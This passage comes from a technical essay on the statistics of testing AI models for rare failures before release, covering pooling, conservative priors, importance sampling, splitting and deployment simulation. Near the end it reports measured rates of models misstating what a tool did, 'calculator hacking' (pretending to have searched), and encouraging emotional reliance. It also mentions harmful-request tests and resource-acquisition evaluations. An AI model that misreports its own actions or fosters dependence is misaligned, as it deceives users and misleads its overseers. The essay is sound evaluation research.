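In practice $\mu$ and $\nu$ are also unknown, so they get their own priors, and the results from all the slices update them. A failure in one slice therefore raises the estimated failure rate in another. But even if the company tested the other slices so heavily that it knew $\mu$ and $\nu$ exactly, that knowledge would be worth only $\nu$ trials in the slice being assessed.

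### An ordinary slice and an exceptional one

Suppose the shared knowledge is equivalent to 10,000 trials at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and a slice then has 2,000 requests without a serious failure. From the slice's own data, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.15%. With the shared knowledge it is 0.025%, which would otherwise take about 12,000 clean requests. That is still two and a half times the company's limit. Reaching the limit would take about 20,000 clean requests in the slice, instead of 29,956.

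Now suppose that another slice has become ten times worse than the average, and that its 2,000 requests turn up two failures, exactly as many as one would expect. Its own data give the correct estimate, 0.1%. The pooled estimate is

$$\frac{1+2}{10{,}000+2{,}000} = 0.025\%,$$

a quarter of the true rate. The pooled 95% upper bound, 0.052%, is also only about half the true rate. The model treats the two failures as mostly bad luck because, before the test, it gave a slice only about one chance in 22,000 of being this bad.

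Shrinkage lowers the average error over all the slices, most of which are ordinary. Certification exists to find the slice that is not.

Pooling can also reverse a verdict about everyday mistakes. In the invented test on 400 Swahili requests, the estimated change was −2 points with a standard error $\sigma$ of 1.4. Suppose that the candidate gains 2 points in the average slice, and that the true changes vary around this with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 1 point. The pooled estimate for Swahili is then

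$$2 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(-2-2) \approx +0.7,$$

with a lower bound of −0.7. The candidate now passes with a tolerance of one point, in a slice where its own test showed a decline of two. If $\tau$ were 3 points, the pooled estimate would be −1.3 and the lower bound −3.4, and the candidate would fail. Everyday mistakes are common enough that the company could estimate $\tau$ from its 40 slices. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, use a model of this kind to compare two classifiers over many data sets, and calculate the probability that the two are practically equivalent.

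### Which slices belong together

Partial pooling assumes that the slices are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the company has no reason to expect more failures in one slice than in another. Usually it does have such reasons. For example, language models train on far less Swahili than English, so pulling the estimates for Swahili slices toward an average drawn mostly from better-covered languages would understate their failure rates.

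One remedy is to pool only within groups of similar slices. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, for example, let results on Python programming inform estimates for C++, but treat programming and law as unrelated. Even similar tasks can differ a lot. They group two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H, but their table shows that GPT-4o got 91% right on BoolQ and 55% on RACE-H. Suppose someone expected about 85% on RACE-H and gave that expectation the weight of 100 trials. After seeing GPT-4o miss 9 of 20 questions, they would estimate its error rate at 20%, although the rate in the sample was 45%. With all 3,498 questions, their estimate would be 44%.

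*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), an early study of small groups, offers a more flexible remedy. Its method predicts each group's result from characteristics such as age and gender, then allows an extra adjustment for the exact combination. A penalty discourages large adjustments. With no penalty, every group keeps its raw result, and with a very large one, all groups get the same average. The method chooses the penalty that gives the best predictions on data it has set aside. In the company's case, the estimate for medical questions in Swahili would also use data from other Swahili slices and from medical questions in other languages.

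To test this, Herlihy and colleagues trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its results on 73,988 admissions as the truth. They then drew test sets of 5,000 and split each into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Across 20 draws, the pooled estimates were much closer to the truth than the raw ones, especially in the small groups. The confidence intervals still contained the truth about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower, a reduction that would otherwise take about 56% more data.

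That last result is an average over all the groups, which matters for certification. If a method's 95% intervals always missed the same two of 40 slices and always covered the other 38, its average coverage would still be exactly 95%. A second data set, of recordings from 105 speakers transcribed by five commercial speech-recognition systems, shows where the misses are likely to be. The error rates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women, and pooling moved both toward the middle. Nobody knows the true rates, so the pooled estimates may be more accurate. But if the gap was as large as it looked before pooling, pooling understated the harm to the group that the systems served worst.

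### Pooling for language models

Later work applied the same idea to language models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that pools test results across tasks and groups of tasks. One example compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 8,025 questions from four benchmarks. The pooled analysis and ordinary significance tests found the same two differences. This is expected when each benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, because its own data then outweigh the information pooled from the others.

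Another example is GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, run with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so the repeated attempts added little information. A beta-binomial model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the data better than one that did not. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) likewise separates the randomness of repeated runs from real differences between tasks. A company that reran 100 Swahili requests 300 times each would have 30,000 results but still know little about the Swahili requests it had not tried.

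In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule would be dangerous in a release test because, like the no-detected-harm rule, it is easier to pass with less data. Suppose an incumbent is right on 90% of 10,000 requests and a candidate is right on 17 of 20. The candidate's interval runs from roughly 65% to 95% and contains the incumbent's, so the two count as equivalent, although the candidate could be 20 points worse. A release test can avoid this problem by using the probability that the decline is smaller than a tolerance, which the approach of Corani and colleagues can provide.

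*HiBayES* is meant for small samples, but its examples use real models, whose true success rates are unknown, so they cannot show whether pooling made the estimates more accurate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that pooled estimates of the benefit of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a resampling method. That stability is useful, but a strong prior can make estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

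Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran a simulation with a known overall success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 test results and the correct mix of tasks, the *HiBayES* model was off by 1.1 points and a model without pooling by 0.8. The 90% intervals were almost six points wide, so this difference means little. In the larger version of the simulation, some of the central estimates for their own method lie below the bottom of its 90% intervals, which is impossible, so that table must contain a mistake. Both versions measured only the overall rate, which is not what pooling is supposed to improve. Researchers have not settled on one approach. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods in its software but concedes that one of its recommendations is evidence in favor of Bayesian methods.

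### Why clean results cannot show how much slices differ

Failures were common in all these studies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measured failure rates from 9% to 58%, and with so many failures one can soon tell whether groups differ. The company's tests will mostly find no failures, so they will provide less evidence of whether its slices differ.

Suppose one candidate fails once in 100,000 uses in every slice, a tenth of the limit. Another never fails in 39 slices but fails four times in 10,000 in the last one, four times the limit. If the company tests 1,000 requests per slice, each candidate has a 67% chance of a clean result, so a clean result gives the company no reason to favor either. If it thought the uniform candidate was 99 times as likely as the lopsided one before the test, it should still think that afterward. More testing does not help as long as the company tests all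 slices equally and every result is clean, because the two probabilities fall at the same rate.

Even one failure would not distinguish the two candidates, since under either one it has to occur in some slice. It takes at least two failures to learn much about how the slices differ. Two failures in the same slice favor the lopsided candidate 40 to 1, and two failures in different slices rule it out. But either candidate would produce two or more failures in the 40,000 requests only about 6% of the time.

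So for rare failures, the answer depends on what the company assumed about $\nu$. The default priors in *HiBayES* assume that groups are very similar, with a typical spread of about 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, or differences of about 10% in the odds of success. On that scale, a slice with ten times the average failure rate would be 23 standard deviations from the average. Luettgau and colleagues used these priors on benchmarks with so much data that the priors hardly affected the results, and the model still estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% right on coding and 84% on reasoning. A few thousand requests per slice without a failure would not be enough data to outweigh the same prior.

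Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deal with this by having the user give a range of priors instead of a single one, such as an expected success rate between 80% and 90%, held with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 trials. The method then reports the resulting range of conclusions. For the slice with two failures in 2,000 requests, letting $\nu$ vary between 1,000 and 100,000 gives estimates from 0.07% down to 0.012%. This range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, which a single figure of 0.025% would not, but the whole range is still below the true rate of 0.1%.

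### Letting a slice stand apart

One way to make pooling safer for exceptional slices is to use a prior with heavy tails, which treats most slices as similar but allows for outliers. Suppose a typical slice has a failure rate within a factor of about 1.6 of the average. If the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution, the chance that a given slice is more than ten times worse than average is about 1 in 500,000. If they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, it is about 1 in 100. An analyst using the t distribution would therefore treat an alarming result as possible evidence of a bad slice, whereas one using the normal distribution would attribute it to luck.

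Another approach is to use a model that can leave individual slices out of the pool. Medical researchers use such models in basket trials, which test one drug on several cancers that share a genetic mutation. The drug may work in most of the cancers and fail in one, and a model that pooled them all could hide the failure. The model therefore gives each cancer a prior probability of belonging to the group rather than standing alone, and updates that probability using the cancer's own results.

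For the assistant, the company might give each slice a 90% chance of belonging to the family described above, with its average of 1 failure in 10,000, and a 10% chance of being an outlier. The prior for outliers might have an average of 1 failure in 1,000 and the weight of 1,000 trials. After two failures in 2,000 requests, the probability that the slice is an outlier rises from 10% to about 42%, and the estimated failure rate is 0.056%, compared with 0.025% if the model does not allow for outliers. After four failures, the probability of being an outlier would be 92%. Allowing for outliers raises the upper bound only slightly for a slice with no failures in 2,000 requests, from 0.025% to 0.028%.

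The company has to specify carefully what failure rates it expects outliers to have. If it assumed only that an outlier's failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, two failures in 2,000 requests would lower the probability that the slice is an outlier to about 0.2%, because most such outliers would have failed hundreds of times. An opt-out is also triggered only by failures. A slice that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 14% chance of handling 2,000 requests without a failure, and the model will then keep it in the pool.

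### What confidence in the design is worth

All these models need a complete prior, which few people can honestly supply. Strigini, who helped argue in 1993 that testing could not establish ultra-high reliability, later worked on a method that needs much less, called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. The user states one belief, such as being 90% sure that a car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The method finds the one that leads to the least confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

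If no failures occur, the least favorable prior is simple. Let $\theta$ be the user's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the limit to be shown. The least favorable prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, where a bad system is hardest to catch. The number of clean trials needed for a final confidence of $c$ is then approximately

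$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires self-driving cars to go 275 million miles without a death. Someone who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million such miles, and someone who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

The same formula gives these figures for one slice of the assistant, if the goal is one failure in a million uses and the company wants to be 95% sure of meeting its limit:

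| Prior confidence that the slice meets the goal | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | none |

At 50% the result is close to the 29,956 of the zero-failure test. In the last row the company does no testing, so its conclusion depends entirely on whether its 95% confidence was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on safety mechanisms that are simple enough to verify, such as a separate system that brings a car to a safe stop, because nobody can yet prove that the machine-learning parts are correct. Good development and thorough checking can support a belief that such a mechanism has no faults, or almost none. For example, an assistant could have an ordinary program that blocks every file deletion the user has not confirmed. That program would justify high confidence about lost files, but it would not justify any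 confidence about wrong doses in medical answers.

A track record can also help. Littlewood and Strigini derived an 11 in 12 chance from ten successes in ten projects, which is enough for the third row of the table. But each of the ten projects would have to have met the goal of one failure in a million, and confirming that would take a lot of operating data.

Beliefs about design can also let slices share evidence. If the company is 95% sure that each of the 40 slices meets the limit, and the uncertainties are independent, the chance that all of them do is only 13%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 45,000 clean requests per slice, starting from 90% confidence in each. But if one safeguard protects the whole assistant, the company may start out 90% sure that all 40 slices meet the goal together. By the same worst-case reasoning, about 12,500 clean requests per slice are then enough.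 However, the 5% limit on false releases no longer holds, because a candidate exactly at the limit in one slice would get through 12,500 requests there without a failure about 29% of the time.

### When caution misleads

The method requires much more testing once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 deaths, a 90% prior confidence would require 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach. For one slice of the assistant, a single failure would raise the requirement from 7,500 requests to about 123,000, if the company assumes that no system fails less than once in a billion uses. The increase is so large because the stated belief is compatible with being 90% sure that the slice practically never fails, and one failure would be strong evidence against that view.

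Choosing a conservative prior is also hard. Zhao and colleagues show that no prior is the worst case for every question, and that reusing one for a different question gives results that are too optimistic. People often overlook this and assume that everything they calculate from a pessimistic-looking prior will be pessimistic too. Suppose the company is 90% sure that a slice meets the goal and has seen 1,000 clean requests there. For a cautious estimate of how sure it can be that the slice meets the limit, the company would put the remaining 10% on a failure rate just above the limit. With the same prior, it would expect about 10 serious failures in a million uses. But the worst case is about 40, which comes from putting the 10% on a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. That rate is low enough to have a fair chance of passing the test and high enough to cause far more failures.

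## The view that tests should aim at likely failures

Partial pooling extracts more information from the requests a company has already tested, but advocates of targeted testing object to how the company chose those requests. If a candidate fails once in 10,000 uses, a random sample consists almost entirely of requests that it handles safely, and each of those adds very little information. The advocates would instead test the requests most likely to cause a failure, then correct the result for that selection.

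Statisticians call the correction importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the share of a slice's real traffic that consists of request $x$, and $f(x)$ the probability that the candidate fails on it. The failure rate in the slice is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x).$$

Here $Q$ is any other set of probabilities the company chooses. The company can therefore draw its test requests from $Q$ and count each failure as $P(x)/Q(x)$ of a failure. If $Q$ makes a request 50 times as common as it is in real use, a failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The weighted failure rate equals the real failure rate on average, as long as every request that could fail has some chance of appearing in the test.

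Suppose that 1% of medical questions in Swahili ask about drug doses, and that the candidate fails on 1% of those and never on anything else. Its failure rate in the slice is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random requests produce one failure on average. If the company makes half of its test requests dose questions, 10,000 requests produce about 50 failures. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, to correct for the oversampling again gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. But the standard error is now about 14% of the rate instead of 100%. A random sample would need about 500,000 requests to be as precise.

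That 50-fold saving depends on all the failures occurring on dose questions. If a tenth of them came from the other 99% of requests, the saving would be less than fivefold, because those failures would still appear rarely and each would have a weight of almost two. The company also has to know $P$, which it would usually estimate from recorded traffic that may not represent future use.

### What an aimed test can miss

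Suppose the candidate also gives dangerous answers about herbal remedies that interact with drugs. These add two failures per 10,000 uses, raising the true rate to three. The company knows only about the dose problem. It draws 90% of its 10,000 test requests from dose questions and, as a precaution, 10% from ordinary traffic.

The dose questions produce about 90 failures and an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. In 82% of such tests no remedy failure appears, so the estimate is a third of the true rate despite its narrow error bar. In most of the others, a single remedy failure appears with a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to 11 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but the company runs only one.

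Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured an error of this kind in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They set up two existing aimed methods to estimate how often a small model would continue a children's story in a highly toxic way. Both estimates came within 8% of a reference figure from about a million random samples. When Liu and colleagues reused the two methods' samples with a broader definition of toxicity, both estimates were about 60% too low.

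Aiming tests at likely failures also cannot reduce the number of clean requests needed for a guarantee, unless the company knows something about where failures do not occur. Consider a candidate that fails at random once in 10,000 uses on every kind of request. Ruling it out takes 29,956 clean requests, whichever ones the company picks. If the company could be certain that only dose questions cause serious failures, 299 clean dose questions would be enough. They would bound the failure rate on dose questions at 1%, which is 1 in 10,000 across all traffic because dose questions make up 1% of it.

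### How far failures cluster

How much an aimed test saves therefore depends partly on the models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, whose title refers to 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They turned nine school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and gave about 100,000 versions of each to three small models. They had each model answer several times and took the majority answer to filter out random slips.

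The remaining failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the ratio used 1 cup of water. The model tended to convert the cups into teaspoons, which the problem did not ask for. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

Kim and colleagues searched for such clusters with the cross-entropy method. It begins by drawing all values equally often, then draws the values that appeared in failures more often in the next round, and repeats this ten times. They then estimated the failure rate by importance sampling, mixing in some draws from the original distribution. These are the results with majority votes of 16 answers:

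| Model | Failure rate on a percentage problem | Range over templates with failures | Templates with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 0.025% | 0.025% to 2.6% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.033% | 0.033% to 2.6% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.061% | 0.020% to 7.2% | 1 |

None of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues could measure was as low as one in 100,000. Where they saw no failures, they report an upper limit of 0.00053%, which would meet the five-nines standard. But that limit assumes a million independent results, and they produced theirs by resampling stored answers to about 100,000 questions, so the real limit is probably higher.

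The aimed test needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally narrow interval when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used majority votes over 16 answers. The next largest gain was 17-fold, and in the worst case the test saved nothing. With votes over four answers on the same template, the 156-fold gain almost disappeared because more of the failures were random errors. An assistant usually answers only once, so its failures may be too scattered for large savings.

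The study's intervals are approximate. Kim and colleagues calculated the gains only for settings where their 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They could check this because they had run the models on every version of each problem. A company testing for rare failures would not know the true rate, so it could not make this check and would have an estimate without a guaranteed bound.

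### Aiming at answers instead of requests

A language model can answer the same request safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

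To avoid so many repetitions, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

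The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model from a supplier may not have. It also gives a rate for one exact request, which may not represent the slice. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated rate for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

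### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

If a failure requires several things to go wrong in sequence, a tester can estimate the probability of each step, given the one before, and multiply them. Four steps with a probability of one in ten each lead to a failure once in 10,000 trials. The tester starts 1,000 trials, keeps the hundred or so that pass the first step, copies those until there are 1,000 again, and runs the copies on to the next step. In the ideal case, four such rounds estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 19% of its value. Random testing would need almost 280,000 trials for the same precision.

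Liu and colleagues apply splitting to a model's answers as the model writes them. At intervals, their method groups the unfinished answers, copies those in rare groups and discards some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Because the method samples from the unaltered model, its better versions stayed within about 2% of the reference when the definition of toxicity broadened.

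Liu and colleagues' estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but this is a weak assurance because a single run can be far off. For a story opening that led to toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000, one of the best versions of their method gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 and was twice as efficient as random sampling, but its results varied from run to run by more than the rate itself. When they formed the groups at random, 91% of the runs returned an estimate of zero.

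*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses steps to obtain a valid upper bound in tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources on its own. The tester starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step. A clean sheet is a record in which every try fails, as in a published test where two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four steps.

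Forty failed tries at the whole task would limit the agent's success rate to 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. Spread over four steps, they limit the chance of passing all four in a row to $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600. What this implies for an agent that keeps trying depends on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count how many attempts at single steps the agent can make while its chance of finishing the task stays within 1%:

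| After a failed attempt, the agent | To finish, it needs | Attempts covered by the clean sheet |
|---|---|---|
| returns to the start | four successes in a row | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
| keeps its progress | four successes in total | 10 |

The bound holds only if the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before, and the test does not check this. Suppose that one session in twelve has a hidden feature, such as a tool with excessive permissions, that lets every step succeed. If each of the 40 tries takes place in a new session, there is about a 3% chance that none succeeds, even though the agent can complete the whole task in one session in twelve.

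The same reasoning could apply to the company's assistant. If it can delete a file the user wants to keep only by making four particular mistakes in order, testing each step eight times without a mistake would limit the failure rate to less than 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Reaching the same limit with random requests would take 29,956 of them without a failure, instead of 32 tests, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the assumption about the steps.

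### Extrapolating from near misses

A request that received a safe answer may still have come close to producing a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures that a small test would not show. They work as follows:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability $u$ that it produces the unwanted behavior.
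2. Convert this into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln u)$, which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to requests too rare to appear in the test.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$, then for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow

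$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives a forecast of $-(\ln n + b)/a$ for the highest score among $n$ requests. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test requests produces the behavior once in 1,000 tries, a score of −1.93, and the fitted line raises the forecast by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in requests. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is then −0.93, a probability of about 8%.

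Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time. They give no uncertainty bounds, and they assume the test requests come from the same distribution as real ones.

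Even then, a small test can miss a rare kind of request that will occur in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyze how this affects the forecast in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. An earlier version of their paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, stresses that the method normally overestimates risk. The line is slightly too steep on average because the highest test scores tend to be rarer than the method assumes. But if the test set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of request, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be much too low.

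This happened with real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

If a kind of request makes up 1 in 5,000 uses of a slice, a test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of including no requests of that kind. In a slice with a million uses a month, such requests would occur about 200 times. If the candidate failed on half of them, those failures alone would reach the company's limit of 1 in 10,000.

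Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts from a related method, but their test did not include this problem. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a simulated deployment, so most requests would have had rewordings in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its riskiest cases fall close to the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. The training requires many risk scores from deployment-sized sets of requests, and it produces a new candidate that the company would have to test again in every slice.

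### Certain lower bounds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability of a harmful answer without sampling error, but the result is only a lower bound. The possible answers to a request form a tree that branches at each word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. Nazeri and colleagues use signals inside the model to explore harmful branches first, then add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The true probability may be higher because they may miss some harmful answers.

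A company could use such a bound to reject a candidate. If one common question makes up 1% of a slice and the harmful answers found have a total probability of 2%, the failure rate in the slice is at least 2 in 10,000. This assumes the classifier was right to label those answers harmful. A search that finds nothing gives a lower bound of zero, which is no evidence of safety. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact interval for a proportion. With no failures, its upper end is a two-sided version of the zero-failure bound, so it doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed.

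### Scoring the estimates

If a method gives only an estimate, a company needs to know how large the method's errors tend to be and in which direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the choice of score can change which method looks best. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Squared error penalizes an estimate of 1 in 1,000 a hundred times as heavily as an estimate of 1 in 100,000, although the lower estimate is more dangerous in a release test. Some scores based on ratios correct this imbalance but become infinite when the estimate is zero, which is common for rare events.

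Parulekar and Liu define the penalty for an estimate $\hat p$ of a true rate $p$ as

$$\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+c)^k}\,dt.$$

The small constant $c$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $k$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Ignoring $c$, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate receive the same penalty when $k = 1.5$, but the underestimate's penalty is almost five times as large when $k = 2$.

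They compared methods on small models and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, a splitting method that works on the model's internal activations beat the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the alternative could score better because it tended to overestimate. The heavier penalty suits a release decision better, but a good average score does not guarantee that the estimate for a particular candidate is high enough. Calculating the score also requires events whose true rates are already known.

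### Two versions in forty slices

The company can easily extend importance sampling to a comparison by running both versions on the same requests from $Q$ and weighting each difference in their scores by $P(x)/Q(x)$. But it knows the incumbent's weaknesses from experience and has to guess the candidate's. Suppose the incumbent fails once in 10,000 uses, always on dose questions, and the update halves those failures but introduces the two failures per 10,000 on herbal remedies. If the company tests mostly dose questions, the results will usually suggest that serious failures have halved, when they have become two and a half times as common.

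The company can search for the candidate's weaknesses separately, as adaptive audits search for weak subgroups. But the search by Kim and colleagues took between 5,000 and a million runs per template, depending on the settings. Repeating it for one version in 40 slices would take between 200,000 and 40 million runs. The bound based on steps may also not hold after an update, because the update may create a new route to failure that skips a step. Extrapolation is too imprecise for the comparison, since a forecast that is often wrong by a factor of ten cannot rule out a doubling.

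Aimed tests are much better at rejecting bad candidates. Suppose a candidate fails on 10% of dose questions, so its failure rate in the slice is ten times the limit. A hundred random requests would usually show no failures, while a hundred dose questions would show about ten. Ten failures are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the candidate fails on at least 5.5% of dose questions. Other requests can only add failures, so its rate in the slice is at least 5.5 in 10,000. The company could reject this candidate after a hundred dose questions and keep the 29,956 random requests for candidates that pass.

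## Whether test results predict behavior in deployment

A company needs to trust a test more to release a candidate than to reject one. A wrong dose in a medical answer counts against the candidate no matter how the company chose the question, but a clean result supports release only if the test requests resemble real use and the grading is correct. Every bound so far has assumed both. Zhang and colleagues treat these as conditions for the company to meet. Littlewood and Strigini, by contrast, came to see the test equipment and the grading method as a growing source of doubt.

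Measured accuracy depends on the mix of requests in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the classifier's actual accuracy would be 90.7%. Reweighting would correct both test results, but only if the testers knew the real proportions and had thought to separate cats from dogs.

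### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids guessing the mix by rerunning a candidate on recorded conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried it at OpenAI on four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The method works like this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the incumbent, and keep each conversation up to that message.
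2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade every reply by fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, such as hateful content and invented facts. It excluded business customers, developers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so a company with a slice for file uploads would learn nothing about it from such a sample.

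Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before looking at how it behaved in real use:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed where it was with GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a set of past requests on which OpenAI's models had misbehaved.
- No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in about 0.003% of conversations or more.

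The data did not support the first hypothesis. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). It beat Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories where both gave forecasts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not call this result confirmatory, because they corrected errors in the inputs after seeing the outcomes. As the third hypothesis predicted, they found no new kind of misbehavior.

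The method did better at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. Three updates and nine comparable categories gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where neither version failed on any prompt. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was correct in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9.

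These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A company relying on the simulation would have expected the update to remove most of this behavior, but its rate more than tripled.

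Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing changed.

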